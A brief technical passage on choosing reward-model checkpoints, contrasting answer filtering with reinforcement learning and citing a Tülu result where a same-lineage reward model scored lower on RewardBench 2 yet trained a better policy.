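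For picking or filtering answers, a developer can reasonably choose the checkpoint that gives the most accurate reward model, even if it comes from another lineage. For reinforcement learning, a checkpoint from the policy's own lineage is the more cautious choice. With Tülu, the reward model from the policy's lineage scored about four points lower on RewardBench 2, but the policy trained with it scored at least three points higher. That result comes from only one policy, so a developer with several candidate reward models would learn more from a short training run with each than from their benchmark scores.
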